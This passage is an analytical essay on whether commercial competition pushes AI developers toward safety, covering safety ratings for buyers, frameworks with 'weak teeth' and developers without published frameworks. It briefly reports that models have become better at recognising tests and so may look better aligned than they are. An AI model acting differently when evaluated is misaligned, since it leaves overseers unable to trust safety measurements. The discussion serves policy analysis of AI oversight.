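Customers may nevertheless pay for some protection against catastrophe without intending to. A bank wants a model that outsiders cannot trick into revealing the bank's secrets, and a developer can use some of the same methods to stop people from tricking the model into explaining how to make a weapon. *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that measured misalignment fell sharply in 2025 even as models became more capable. One would expect this kind of progress from companies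 competing to sell obedient AI agents. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at recognising tests, which could make them look better aligned than they are.

Some customers want fewer restrictions. Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon after worries about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans led it to refuse unrestricted use of its model. The company's beliefs explain its caution here, and competition made that caution more expensive because the Pentagon could turn to other developers.

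### Safety ratings for buyers

Ratings can help customers reward safety by making it easier to compare models. At the end of 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general tests of capability but trailed other leading models in safety, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly less capable but ranked first for safety. Gemini 3's capability prompted Altman's "code red", but there are no reports that he or any other chief executive reacted in the same way to Claude's safety ranking.

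More detailed ratings followed in 2026. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index meant to help buyers choose between models. Its score gives more weight to how often a model refuses harmful requests, but also counts how often it answers harmless ones, since otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

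Artificial Analysis's Safety Index measures some protection against catastrophes, which the company's main index does not. Its requests concern harms that almost everyone condemns, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Artificial Analysis chose these harms because its business partners said these concerned them most. The partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, so at least some large businesses want this information. They may want it more to protect themselves from lawsuits and bad publicity than to protect the public.

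The index is too new to have changed how developers behave. It does not yet cover deception and does not measure whether a model might escape its developer's control. A developer could improve its score by training a model to refuse more requests that resemble those in the tests, without making progress on these harder problems.

### Whether visible precautions displace costly ones

Critics of the race to the top worry that competition rewards only the precautions outsiders can see. Suppose a developer moves 20 of its 100 safety researchers from protecting its model weights against theft to improving its score on a public safety test. The model would look safer to customers, but the company might have become more dangerous. English hospitals made a similar trade in the 1990s, when they shortened waiting times while more of their heart attack patients died.

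A framework can also look stricter than it is. The Future of Life Institute says many have "weak teeth" because they can lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy criticises Meta for defining its thresholds so narrowly that a model could help with one important step of an attack without triggering some safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress.

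OpenAI may be an example of displacement. It published its Preparedness Framework while its Superalignment team, according to people familiar with the work, was not getting the computing power it had been promised. But nobody has shown that work on the framework used up that computing power.

Defenders reply that public promises can force a company to do costly work that outsiders don't see. Anthropic says it built its classifiers because of such a promise. Companies can also disclose such work, as Moonshot did when it described its filtering and showed how much capability it had given up. Anthropic's risk reports now cover some models that it uses only internally, and Williams and Freund think this makes up for part of what the company removed from its policy.

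Some expensive precautions do not depend on competition. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had studied the inner workings of AI models for about four years although the research had no commercial value. He also said the company had delayed its first version of Claude by about six months in 2022, partly to avoid starting a race, and he thinks the delay had commercial costs. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people outside Anthropic knew about the delay at the time, so it put no pressure on rivals to be equally careful.

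Public reporting has not steadily improved either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. If competition reliably rewarded visible safety, developers should have disclosed more as the market grew more crowded.

### Developers that did not follow

The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had not published a safety framework, and that Mistral had yet to publish a full one. Z.ai and Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish theirs. xAI had a framework, but the institute found no procedure linking the crossing of a danger threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

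In *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, calls the difficulty of getting every developer to adopt safety practices the "adoption problem". He accepts that competition can push developers to fix faults that upset their customers, but argues that this doesn't ensure that all of them act safely. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and AI capabilities can change a great deal in that time.

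Partial adoption reduces the risk that AI systems will escape control, but it does less to prevent misuse, because criminals can use any capable model that lacks safeguards. Adler therefore wants governments to set minimum safety practices for every frontier developer. Anthropic similarly writes in its own policy that third-party oversight of all relevant developers is probably the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations.
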